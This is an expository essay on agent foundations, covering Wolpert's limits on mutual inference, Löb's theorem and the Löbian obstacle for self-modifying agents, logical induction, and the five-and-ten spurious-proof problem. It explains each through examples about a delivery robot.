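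Wolpert stresses that this result requires few assumptions. It holds even in a finite, deterministic universe, and even for machines that can compute what no Turing machine can. Even if the correct answer is stored in the robot's memory, the answer the robot gives would still be wrong. A team of devices has the same limit even if an overseer passes each question to a suitable member, because the team counts as one device with its own final answer.

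The result is also narrow, because it shows only that the robot can't infer its own light. The programmer may be able to infer it, and the robot may infer any number of facts about doors.

### Two devices that answer questions about each other

Wolpert next proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Two devices with setup functions X₁ and X₂ are *distinguishable* if every possible setup x₁ of one is compatible with every possible setup x₂ of the other, meaning that some history u in U has both X₁(u) = x₁ and X₂(u) = x₂. One device weakly infers another if it weakly infers that device's answer.

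Suppose the programmer and the robot could each predict the other's answers. The programmer would have a setup that correctly answers "Is the robot's answer yes?", and the robot would have a setup that correctly answers "Is the programmer's answer no?" Because the programmer and the robot are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, the programmer is right only if her answer matches the robot's, and the robot is right only if its answer differs from hers, so one of them is wrong.

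The programmer and the robot can still each hold the other's complete program text, but under the theorem at most one of them can use it to guarantee correct answers about the other. The theorem doesn't determine which one, and having made the robot doesn't by itself give the programmer an advantage. If the robot answers in the morning and she reads its answer before giving hers in the afternoon, she can answer correctly about it. The robot has the advantage if it reads her answer first.

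Wolpert shows that more inference is possible among three devices than between two. Three devices can infer each other in a ring, even if each pair is distinguishable. For example, the programmer could infer the robot, the robot could infer the caretaker, and the caretaker could infer the programmer. The ring is impossible if every combination of the three devices' setups can occur.

The theorem also applies to a single robot at different times, since Wolpert treats the same computer at two moments as two devices. If any Monday question can be paired with any Friday question, the robot can't be infallible both on Monday about what it will answer on Friday and on Friday about what it answered on Monday. What the robot should believe about its own choice before making it is a separate problem.

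### When the programmer sets the robot's initial state

Whether the programmer and the robot are distinguishable depends on what their setup functions describe. Suppose her setup is the prior she installs on Monday, and the robot's setup is the prior it starts with. There is no history in which she installs the heads version and the robot starts with the tails version, so the two aren't distinguishable and the theorem about mutual inference doesn't apply.

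Now suppose the setups are the questions that the programmer and the robot each consider on Friday, and the caretaker draws each one's question separately. If every pair of questions can occur, the programmer and the robot are distinguishable, even though she wrote its code and chose its prior. The theorem then applies unless something about how the robot was made still restricts which questions can occur together.

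Two devices that aren't distinguishable can sometimes infer each other. Suppose the programmer makes the robot always consider the counterpart of her question. When she considers "Is the robot's answer yes?", it considers "Is the programmer's answer yes?", and they give the same answer. When both questions ask about "no", they give opposite answers. Both are always right, because the combination of questions that caused the contradiction never occurs.

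The programmer may have a stronger ability, which Wolpert calls *strong inference*. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and each of the two questions about B's answer, A has a setup that both forces B into that setup and guarantees a correct answer to the question. The programmer strongly infers the robot if she can give it any input she likes, run a copy of its code on the same input and read off the answer.

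Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If the programmer and the robot could, she would have a setup that always makes her answer match the robot's. The robot would then have a setup that forces her into that one and makes its answer differ from hers. Their answers would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

He also showed that a device that strongly infers a second device can weakly infer everything the second device can, and that no device can infer itself. Suppose the programmer strongly infers the robot, meaning that she can set its input and correctly predict its answer in every case. If the robot could weakly infer her answer, she could infer her own answer through it, which is impossible. So the robot can't even weakly infer her answer. The theorem about distinguishable devices left open which of the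 two could infer the other, but under strong inference only the maker can infer the product. The robot can't gain the same power over its builder by rerunning the builder's code on heads or tails, because a rerun doesn't change the toss that the original builder used.

Wolpert defines a *universal device* as one that strongly infers every other device in its universe and weakly infers every other feature under consideration. A universe can contain at most one, because two would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. This is what Wolpert means when he claims that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. Many devices may still each strongly infer some others, as in a chain of programmers and programs. Wolpert jokingly calls the limit of one universal device, together with the theorem about mutual weak inference, a "monotheism theorem".

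A robot might still be able to predict a second robot built with the same code. Wolpert calls two devices copies if they allow the same pairings of setup and answer, apart from relabelling, and he proves that one copy can weakly infer another even when they are distinguishable. Strong inference between copies requires infinitely many setups, so robots with a fixed amount of memory can't achieve it.

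### Whether approximate prediction is enough

Wolpert's theorems rule out a guarantee that a prediction will be correct, but few predictions need one to be useful. A robot that correctly forecasts 99 of its programmer's next 100 decisions is useful even if it can't be certain of any of them. Whether it can be that accurate depends on how its forecasts affect the decisions.

Better statistics cannot help the robot predict the lamp. The robot is wrong every time, even if it chooses its announcement by tossing a coin, because the switch does the opposite of whatever it announces. The same applies if the programmer hears the robot's forecast each Friday and does the opposite. Allowing a margin of error helps when the outcome changes gradually with the forecast, as with the late delivery. If the programmer forecasts a delay of 12 minutes, the robot makes up 4 minutes and arrives 16 minutes late.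 Her forecast is within 5 minutes of the actual delay, even though she has not found the fixed point, where the two would match exactly.

The objection is stronger for mutual inference. Wolpert assigns probabilities to histories and measures a device's accuracy as its chance of a right answer minus its chance of a wrong one, averaged over the possible questions, with the best setup for each. A device with an accuracy of 1 is always right, and one with an accuracy of 0 does no better than a coin toss. He constructs two distinguishable devices that predict each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1. Every pair of questions can occur, as distinguishability requires, but mismatched pairs are extremely rare. The theorem still holds for these devices, but it has almost no effect on how often they are right.

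A substantial limit returns if the questions are statistically independent. If each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 by always being right on one question and guessing on the other, which makes each right 75 per cent of the time. But if the programmer is always right about the robot, the robot is right about her only half the time. Her answer matches the robot's for one of her questions and differs for the other, and the robot can't tell from its own question which one she is considering. The objection therefore succeeds when the programmer's and the robot's questions tend to go together, and fails when they are independent.

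Uncertainty also weakens a result that favours the programmer. If she strongly infers a robot that is always right about the doors, she can always be right about them too. Wolpert shows that this no longer follows if the robot is only almost always right. In his example, one device answers with accuracy close to 1, and a second device strongly infers it but has accuracy 0. The second device can emulate the first only in rare histories, and in those histories the first does no better than chance. A programmer who can reproduce her robot's answers in every test may therefore learn little about the doors from those answers, if the tests happen to fall within the few conditions in which the robot guesses.

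## Whether an agent can prove that its maker or successor reasons soundly

A programmer who can run a copy of her robot can check its answers one at a time. But she builds a better reasoner to get answers she could not have worked out herself, and for those she needs a general guarantee that whatever the robot proves is true. A robot that writes its replacement needs the same guarantee about the replacement, and a robot that reads the file on how it was made might want one about its maker.

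In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true.

### What a theory can't prove about itself

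Proofs are finite texts and numbers can encode texts, so a theory of arithmetic T can express claims about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence meaning that T proves φ, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, covers every consistent theory with enough arithmetic. With ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove", it reads

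$$T \nvdash \neg\Box\bot$$

An inconsistent theory does prove its own consistency, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A theory's proof of its own consistency would therefore show that the theory is inconsistent.

Consistency is also not enough for a maker, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Suppose someone adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

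Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 deals with soundness, one sentence at a time. The sentence □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

T can therefore prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) only if T already proves φ. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

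The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ hold, then □ψ holds.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The *diagonal lemma* provides such sentences, much as Kleene's theorem provides programs with their own text. Choose ψ so that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

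1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). By the first two facts, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. The sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

A theory that vouched for its own proofs on every question would prove every sentence, true or false.

### A successor that acts only on proofs

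Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A *tiling* agent approves of building agents much like itself, so its design repeats across generations like tiles across a floor.

Suppose the delivery robot takes an action b only if it can prove b → G in its theory T, where G is the goal that no parcel gets lost. It is considering building a successor with the same theory and rule but a faster processor. It would like to reason as follows.

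1. The successor will take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b → G.
2. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, no parcel will get lost.

The robot can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. For step 2, it has to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. Because of this limit, called the *Löbian obstacle*, the robot can approve the successor by this argument only if T proves in advance that every action open to the successor is safe, in which case the successor has no need to look for proofs.

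An agent that could foresee and check each of its successor's actions would avoid the problem, but it would gain little from building the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust its successor without knowing what the successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean Principle.

The obstacle applies equally to a cleverer successor, an exact copy of the robot, and the same robot tomorrow. Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine checking whether it will reason correctly after a change can't even affirm that it reasons soundly before the change.

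### Each generation trusts a weaker theory

A robot can prove a successor sound if the successor's theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T₂ is T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A robot that reasons in T₅ can prove that whatever a T₄ successor proves is true, so it can complete step 2 and build one. That successor can build a T₃ robot. The fifth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve any further robot by this method, including a copy of itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes this obstacle as a sequence of agents whose theories must get weaker at each step.

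The later robots wouldn't be noticeably worse at delivering parcels, because T₀ already proves the arithmetic the job needs. The only problem would be that they'd eventually run out of successors they could approve.

A stronger starting theory can delay the end of the chain of successors but can't prevent it. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. A robot that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor that reasons in T₁₀₀, or in any other Tₙ, but each later successor must then use a theory with a lower index. Logicians can extend the series much further by labeling the theories with infinite numbers called ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

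### From the product back to its maker

The same theorems limit what the robot can prove about its maker. If both reason in T, then by Gödel's theorem the robot can't prove T consistent unless T is inconsistent. If the robot instead reasons in a weaker theory S, T proves everything S proves. So if S proved T consistent, T would prove it too, and T would therefore be inconsistent.

Some pairs of theories are not comparable in this way, because each proves things that the other can't. Even then, two consistent theories with enough arithmetic can't each prove the other consistent. Suppose that S proves T consistent and T proves S consistent. T can then prove its own consistency as follows. If T were inconsistent, S would prove that T is inconsistent, because a proof of a contradiction in T can be verified with the arithmetic in S. S also proves that T is consistent, so S would be inconsistent.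 But T proves that S is consistent, so T proves that T is consistent too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent.

Wolpert's theorem about strong inference has a similar form, since two devices can't strongly infer each other. In his theorem the advantage goes to the device that can set the other's input, whereas here it goes to the agent with the stronger theory. A programmer could install a theory stronger than her own, and the robot might then prove hers consistent, but she couldn't have proved the robot's theory consistent before switching it on.

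These results rule out a general proof, but the robot can still prove narrower claims. If no proof in T of under a million symbols ends in a contradiction, the robot can in principle establish this by checking every proof under that length. If its maker's methods have produced thousands of theorems and no contradiction, the robot can also treat that record as evidence for relying on them, though not as a proof.

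The robot can also assume what it can't prove, by adding an axiom that T, its maker's theory, is consistent. It can then prove T consistent in one line, but Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving its own expanded theory consistent. Mathematicians do something similar when they use set theory to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, a proof that is only as convincing as set theory itself.

A proof that T is sound would leave out much of what the robot might want to know about how it was made. T could be sound even if the programmer gave the robot a bad goal or chose its beliefs about doors by tossing a coin.

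### Keeping one theory through every generation

One way to avoid the obstacle is to keep the successor from acting. Weaver considers reducing it to a theorem-proving assistant that gives each proof to the robot, which checks it line by line and accepts the conclusion. The robot doesn't need to establish that everything T proves is true, because it can check each proof itself. For a machine that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests a corresponding restriction on which parts of its code it may change. With a theorem-proving assistant, the robot must still check everything first and do all the acting itself. Weaver calls the problem much harder if the successor is allowed to act.

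The 2013 draft includes a method, due to Benja Fallenstein, that lets a successor act while keeping its parent's theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for some whole number, but no axiom fixes its value. The theory also includes a principle weaker than the claim that everything the theory proves is true: if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, then the claim is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the robot must prove that no parcel will get lost over the next κ days. Its successor takes over tomorrow and acts only when it can prove, in the same theory, that no parcel will get lost over the κ days from then. By the weaker principle, the robot can conclude that no parcel will get lost in the κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If no parcel gets lost today either, that covers all κ days. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

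The drawback is that the robot never learns how long κ days is. It can prove safety for κ days but not forever. Someone outside who accepts the theory for every possible value of κ can conclude that no parcel will ever get lost. The robot can't, because the conclusion requires a principle that its theory leaves out.

In another construction from the draft, each generation reasons in a different theory but the sequence never ends. The countdown starts from the number that encodes the first proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, there is no such number and the countdown never reaches zero. Each theory can still prove the next one consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a successor's proofs of claims that a single counterexample would refute, because if a counterexample existed, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic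 could prove that it was one and so could not prove the claim. But the argument that the whole sequence is safe depends on the consistency of set theory, which no robot in the sequence proves.

### Trust in degrees

Löb's theorem is about proof. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile.

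An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly can still run into paradox. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2." If the agent's probability is below 1/2, the sentence is true and the agent can see that it is. If the probability is 1/2 or more, the agent can see that the sentence is false. Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this in 2013 by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. They proved that there is a way P of assigning probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P, such that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

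$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

The agent knows each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but never exactly. It can give the paradoxical sentence a probability of 1/2 but can't tell whether that probability is just below 1/2. Demski and colleagues note that no practical computation could carry out this scheme.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences that a program can carry out, though very slowly. The program, called a *logical inductor*, revises its probabilities every day while a separate process lists theorems one by one. The probabilities serve as prices at which traders can bet on the sentences. The inductor must set them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited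 loss. Suppose a sequence of true, provable sentences is easy to write down, but each sentence takes very long to prove. A trader could profit by buying those sentences whenever their prices were low, so the inductor has to learn to give them high probabilities before their proofs arrive.

A logical inductor can learn to rely on a theory that it can't prove consistent. If the theory is consistent, the inductor learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in it will find nothing within any number of steps that a program can specify in advance, however fast that number grows from day to day. It never becomes certain that the search will go on forever, because it keeps some probability on every claim that its theory can't refute. A robot that shares its maker's theory would become as confident in the maker's theory as in its own, since both depend on the same search.

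The inductor also trusts its own future judgement. Ordinary probability theory requires only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities the agent expects to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, shows by example that this isn't enough for trust. In a version of the example adapted to the robot, the robot gives "the door is unlocked" a probability of 1/2 and is certain that by Friday it will believe the opposite of the truth. Its expected Friday probability is 1/2, as the rule requires, but it shouldn't rely on what it will think on Friday.

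Trust requires something more like this: given that its later probability for φ will be above p, the robot's present probability for φ is at least p. The paradoxical sentence is an exception here too. Let φ be "My later probability for this sentence will be below p." If the robot learns that its later probability will be above p, it should give φ a probability of 0. The theorem gets round this by blurring the threshold. Let Ind(x > p) be 0 when x is p or less, rise steadily to 1 as x goes from p to p + δ for some small δ, and then stay at 1. For a suitable later day f(n), the inductor's expectations on day n satisfy

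$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\right] \;\gtrsim_n\; p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathrm{Ind}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\right]$$

Here φₙ is the nth sentence in a list that an efficient program can write out, ℙ with subscript f(n) gives the inductor's probabilities on day f(n), and 𝟙(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The symbol ≳ₙ means "at least as large as, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Dividing by the expectation on the right gives roughly the requirement above.

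The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the error takes to shrink, and *Logical Induction* acknowledges that convergence may take a very long time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that the algorithm wastes resources and does not make decisions. The theorem also covers only later stages of the same inductor, so it doesn't establish whether a robot should trust a successor that runs different code.

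### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues replace soundness with a weaker standard. They define an agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to make any of a particular set of possible modifications to the other. A design tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later ones. They study *updateless* agents, which choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

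Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that what the agent gets depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. The two therefore have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a decision that it has not yet made.

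They then consider an agent that chooses each action separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now. An agent that can get stuck like this has a reason to rewrite itself. One theorem avoids this problem by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each single action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take itself. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

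In their most detailed theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule instead. The agent knows that it will follow the rule but not which action the rule will produce. The theorem also needs four assumptions.

- A modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and doesn't cause further modifications.
- Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then responding in the new way anyway.
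- If the agent chose the best pair of responses to two observations together, it would expect to pick the same response to the second as when it chooses that response alone.
- The agent expects the response in the best pair, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.

Under these assumptions, forcing a particular future response can't be worth more than leaving the decision rule to choose. The last assumption is very strong. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admits that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. The proof also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations, which raise the same problems of self-reference that Christiano and colleagues addressed. The paper presents all its theorems as preliminary sketches. The hope is to base a more realistic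 version on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for choosing commitments.

The definition of trust also limits these results, because the theorems hold for any prior and utility function that meet their assumptions. A robot made on heads and a robot made on tails could both satisfy them, and each would be content to keep the beliefs its coin toss gave it. A robot that wanted to steal parcels could be just as stable. The theorems show when a design will persist, which a maker needs to know, but they give the robot no reason to think the design was good.

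### Agents that never act on proof alone

People hire assistants, install software and teach students without proving that any of them reasons soundly. If no real agent acts only on proofs, the Löbian obstacle might affect only hypothetical agents that do.

The Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the new version will achieve higher utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* classes it as a utility maximizer that requires proof where others only calculate, and points out that agents based on proof must still assume a prior over environments. If that prior is wrong, the machine can prove that a rewrite is an improvement when the rewrite actually makes it perform worse.

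Engineers also routinely prove facts about particular programs. If the robot replaces its wheel controller, it can require a proof that the new one never drives it faster than walking speed. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the controller doesn't search for proofs that the robot would then have to trust. The obstacle arises when the robot replaces the part that decides which proofs to act on. The objection therefore succeeds for most changes an engineer would make today, but not for a change to the robot's own reasoning.

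An agent doesn't avoid this problem simply by acting on belief instead of proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. In these logics, knowledge and belief obey counterparts of the three facts in Löb's proof, so Löb's theorem holds if the logic also allows self-referential sentences. The theorem then makes every sentence provable in the logics of knowledge, because they include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. It makes a contradiction provable in the logics of belief, because they include the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. The paper concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. Models without self-referential sentences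 aren't affected.

The objection is strongest for agents that accept a known risk of error. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes one such system, SEA, built around an AI model that never changes. SEA can modify only the software around the model and a small add-on that steers it. It accepts each change only after a statistical test, which issues a certificate and counts against a fixed error budget. The guarantee is meant to hold whenever the system checks, however often it has checked before.

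SEA needs no proof that its successor is sound, but its restrictions are much like those Weaver suggested for machines that rewrite their own code. Its tests certify changes to the add-on and the software. The model itself stays as its makers left it, so the tests can only select among behaviours it already produces.

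## What an agent can believe about a choice it has not yet made

The delivery robot can't prove in general that it reasons soundly, but it has its own code. If a choice is simple enough, the robot could run that code to find out what it will do. Suppose it is deciding between the short route and the long one. It isn't obvious that, before deciding, the robot should have any view about which route it will take.

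The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that an agent should assign no probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, an agent making a choice gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and under the strong thesis it gives them no probabilities at all. On Levi's view, both apply only to the choice at hand, so an agent may still forecast what it will choose next Tuesday.

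### Betting on one's own act

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong thesis with an argument about bets. It has three premises.

1. An option is open to an agent only if the agent isn't certain that it won't take it.
2. An agent's probability for an event equals its betting rate, which is the highest price it would pay for a bet on the event, divided by the prize.
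3. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that is open to the agent, or they would give no guidance.

Suppose the robot values the short route at 2.5, for the minutes it expects to save, and the long route at 0. Someone offers it a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if the robot takes the short route. The robot has four options.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 2.5 + 10 − 9 = 3.5 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
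| Refuse the bet | 2.5 | 0 |

Taking the bet and the short route is the best option at any price below 10, and at exactly 10 the robot still loses nothing by it. Its betting rate is therefore 10/10, or 1, and by premise 2 it is certain to take the short route. By premise 1, the long route was never open to it. The same reasoning works for every choice, so a rational agent's only open options would be the ones it is rational to take, which contradicts premise 3. Levi concludes that the robot should not have a probability for its route that also sets its betting rate.

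In Spohn's betting argument, whether an agent accepts a bet on its own act depends on how much it would gain. In Rabinowicz's illustration, an agent would switch to an act if a bet on it brought a net gain of more than 4. It therefore accepts a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, for a gain of 5, but refuses one that costs 4 and pays 6, for a gain of 2. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 in both bets, so no single betting rate describes the agent. Spohn also argues, more simply, that an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is, so the probability plays no part in the choice.

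Rabinowicz replies to Levi that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. Similarly, Levi's robot shouldn't pay 10 for a bet that pays back at most 10 if it has any doubt about its route. Levi answers that the robot has no room for such doubt, because taking the bet and the short route together is a single option under its control.

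Levi is right about his own example, but his answer makes premise 2 hard to accept. The robot pays 10 because it can act so that it wins the bet, so the price reflects what it can bring about rather than what it expected before the offer. Rabinowicz draws much the same conclusion. Offering a bet can change the probability the bet is supposed to measure, so the agent may have a probability without a betting rate.

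Rabinowicz also describes a test that does not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to either buy or sell a bet at a stated price, with no idea which it will have to do. Suppose the bet pays 10 if the agent performs the act, and the agent's probability for the act is 0.7. At a price of 6 it would lose 1 on average by selling, and at a price of 8 it would lose 1 on average by buying. An agent that judges by the worst case accepts only at 7, which reveals its probability of 0.7. He admits that agents are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will ask of them.

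Levi's claim is more modest than his slogan. He allows that an agent can assign probabilities to its options without contradicting itself, but denies that it can use them to calculate the value of those options. He calls these probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

### Which version survives

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for an agent's probabilities about its own options. One of his objections is that if the robot gave the short route a probability of 0.7 yesterday, it learns nothing new about the route by starting to decide, and standard probability theory gives it no reason to drop the figure. Another is that the thesis also rules out probabilities for events that depend on the choice, such as a complaint that the caretaker will make exactly when the robot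 takes the short route.

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps like these are common. A detective who found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over in the afternoon hasn't yet formed a new opinion, and it would be misleading to report the one she held in the morning. The example makes the gaps less worrying, but it doesn't show that an agent must have them.

James Joyce goes further than Hájek and argues that deliberation requires self-prediction. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his model. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on that option, and once the agent is certain, it has decided. Beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling, so the agent's growing confidence is itself evidence that the belief is true. If the belief had no effect, this would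 be wishful thinking. Joyce adds that a deliberating agent is free to ignore any other evidence about what it is likely to do, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce uses "belief" for what Levi's side would call an intention. Their example is a hotel guest whose host asks whether he will have toast today and also whether he expects to order it. While he is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first. His phone, which isn't making the choice, might forecast his order from past breakfasts.

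Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about whether it is rational to *take into account* predictions of one's choice, whereas Hájek understands it as a claim about *having* the probabilities. This distinction settles most of the dispute. The robot can store a probability of 0.7 in a memory cell while it decides, so the strong thesis is false as a claim about what probabilities an agent can have. A narrower rule about using them still holds, because the fact that the robot will probably take the short route is not in itself a reason to take it.

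A self-prediction can still affect a choice indirectly. Suppose a thief who is good at predicting the robot waits on whichever route he expects it to take. As the robot leans towards the short route, it has more reason to think the thief is there, so the long route looks better. If it then leans towards the long route, the same reasoning makes the short route look better. Rabinowicz uses a puzzle of this kind, known as Death in Damascus, to argue that an agent's probabilities for its own acts help explain why some decisions are unstable. He also suggests that an agent can save effort by thinking less about an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose.

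None of this helps an agent that is already certain what it will do. For such an agent, comparing the options can fail even when the choice is trivial.

### Five dollars or ten

A robot can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and the program that determines its payoff, which is the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the robot the following code.

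- Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
- If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
- Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the robot takes the five, even though the ten is the better bill and also the default. Let φ be the sentence "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0."

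1. Suppose φ has a proof that the search can find.
2. The robot finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The robot gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. The robot doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of φ is true as well.
5. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The robot's theory can prove this by working through steps 1 to 4 with the robot's code.
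6. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this also proves φ, so the proof of φ exists.
7. The search finds the proof, and the robot takes the five.

Everything the robot has proved is true. It can also prove "If I take the ten, I get $10" directly from the payoff program. That sentence and "If I take the ten, I get $0" are both true of a robot that never takes the ten, and together they imply that it never will. The problem is that the code bases its choice on the $0 sentence.

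Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the robot's own choice makes the proof's conclusion true. They consider the objection that the example is rigged because they programmed the robot to take the five in response to a proof. If the robot instead searches short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds, it takes the ten in this example, because the proof that the ten pays more is very short. But a more complicated payoff program that pays the same amounts makes that proof longer without adding much to the spurious one, so the robot finds the spurious proof first and takes the five.

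An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem if it is certain that it won't take the ten. It would normally value the ten using the probability of each payoff given that it takes the ten, but calculating that probability now means dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

People have no trouble with this choice. Someone who knows that she will take the ten might think she would have to be blind to take the five. That absurd thought does no harm because it concerns the worse option, whereas the robot makes an equally absurd prediction about the better one.

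### Repairs and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the robot slightly unsure which way it will turn, since its hardware could always fail, prevents the division by zero but doesn't make its estimates sensible. Suppose the robot would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged robot does many things badly. So it always turns left, and may never find out that the right-hand path is better.

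Under the *chicken rule*, the robot takes the ten if it proves that it will take the five, and takes the five if it proves that it will take the ten. This blocks the spurious proof of φ, provided the robot's theory is consistent. If the theory proved φ, it could use φ and the payoff program to prove that the robot takes the five. The rule would then make the robot take the ten, and the theory could prove that too, which is a contradiction. In the comments under abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant writes that an agent with this rule, given enough time, will prove the correct payoff for each bill.

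One drawback of the rule is that the robot can never prove in advance what it will do, however easy the choice. A faulty proof searcher would also be dangerous, because a mistaken proof that the robot will take the ten makes it take the five. Garrabrant points out that the rule works if the robot draws every consequence of what it proves, but a searcher that finds theorems haphazardly might miss "I take the five" and still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2". That sentence wouldn't trigger the rule, and the robot could use it to complete the spurious argument.

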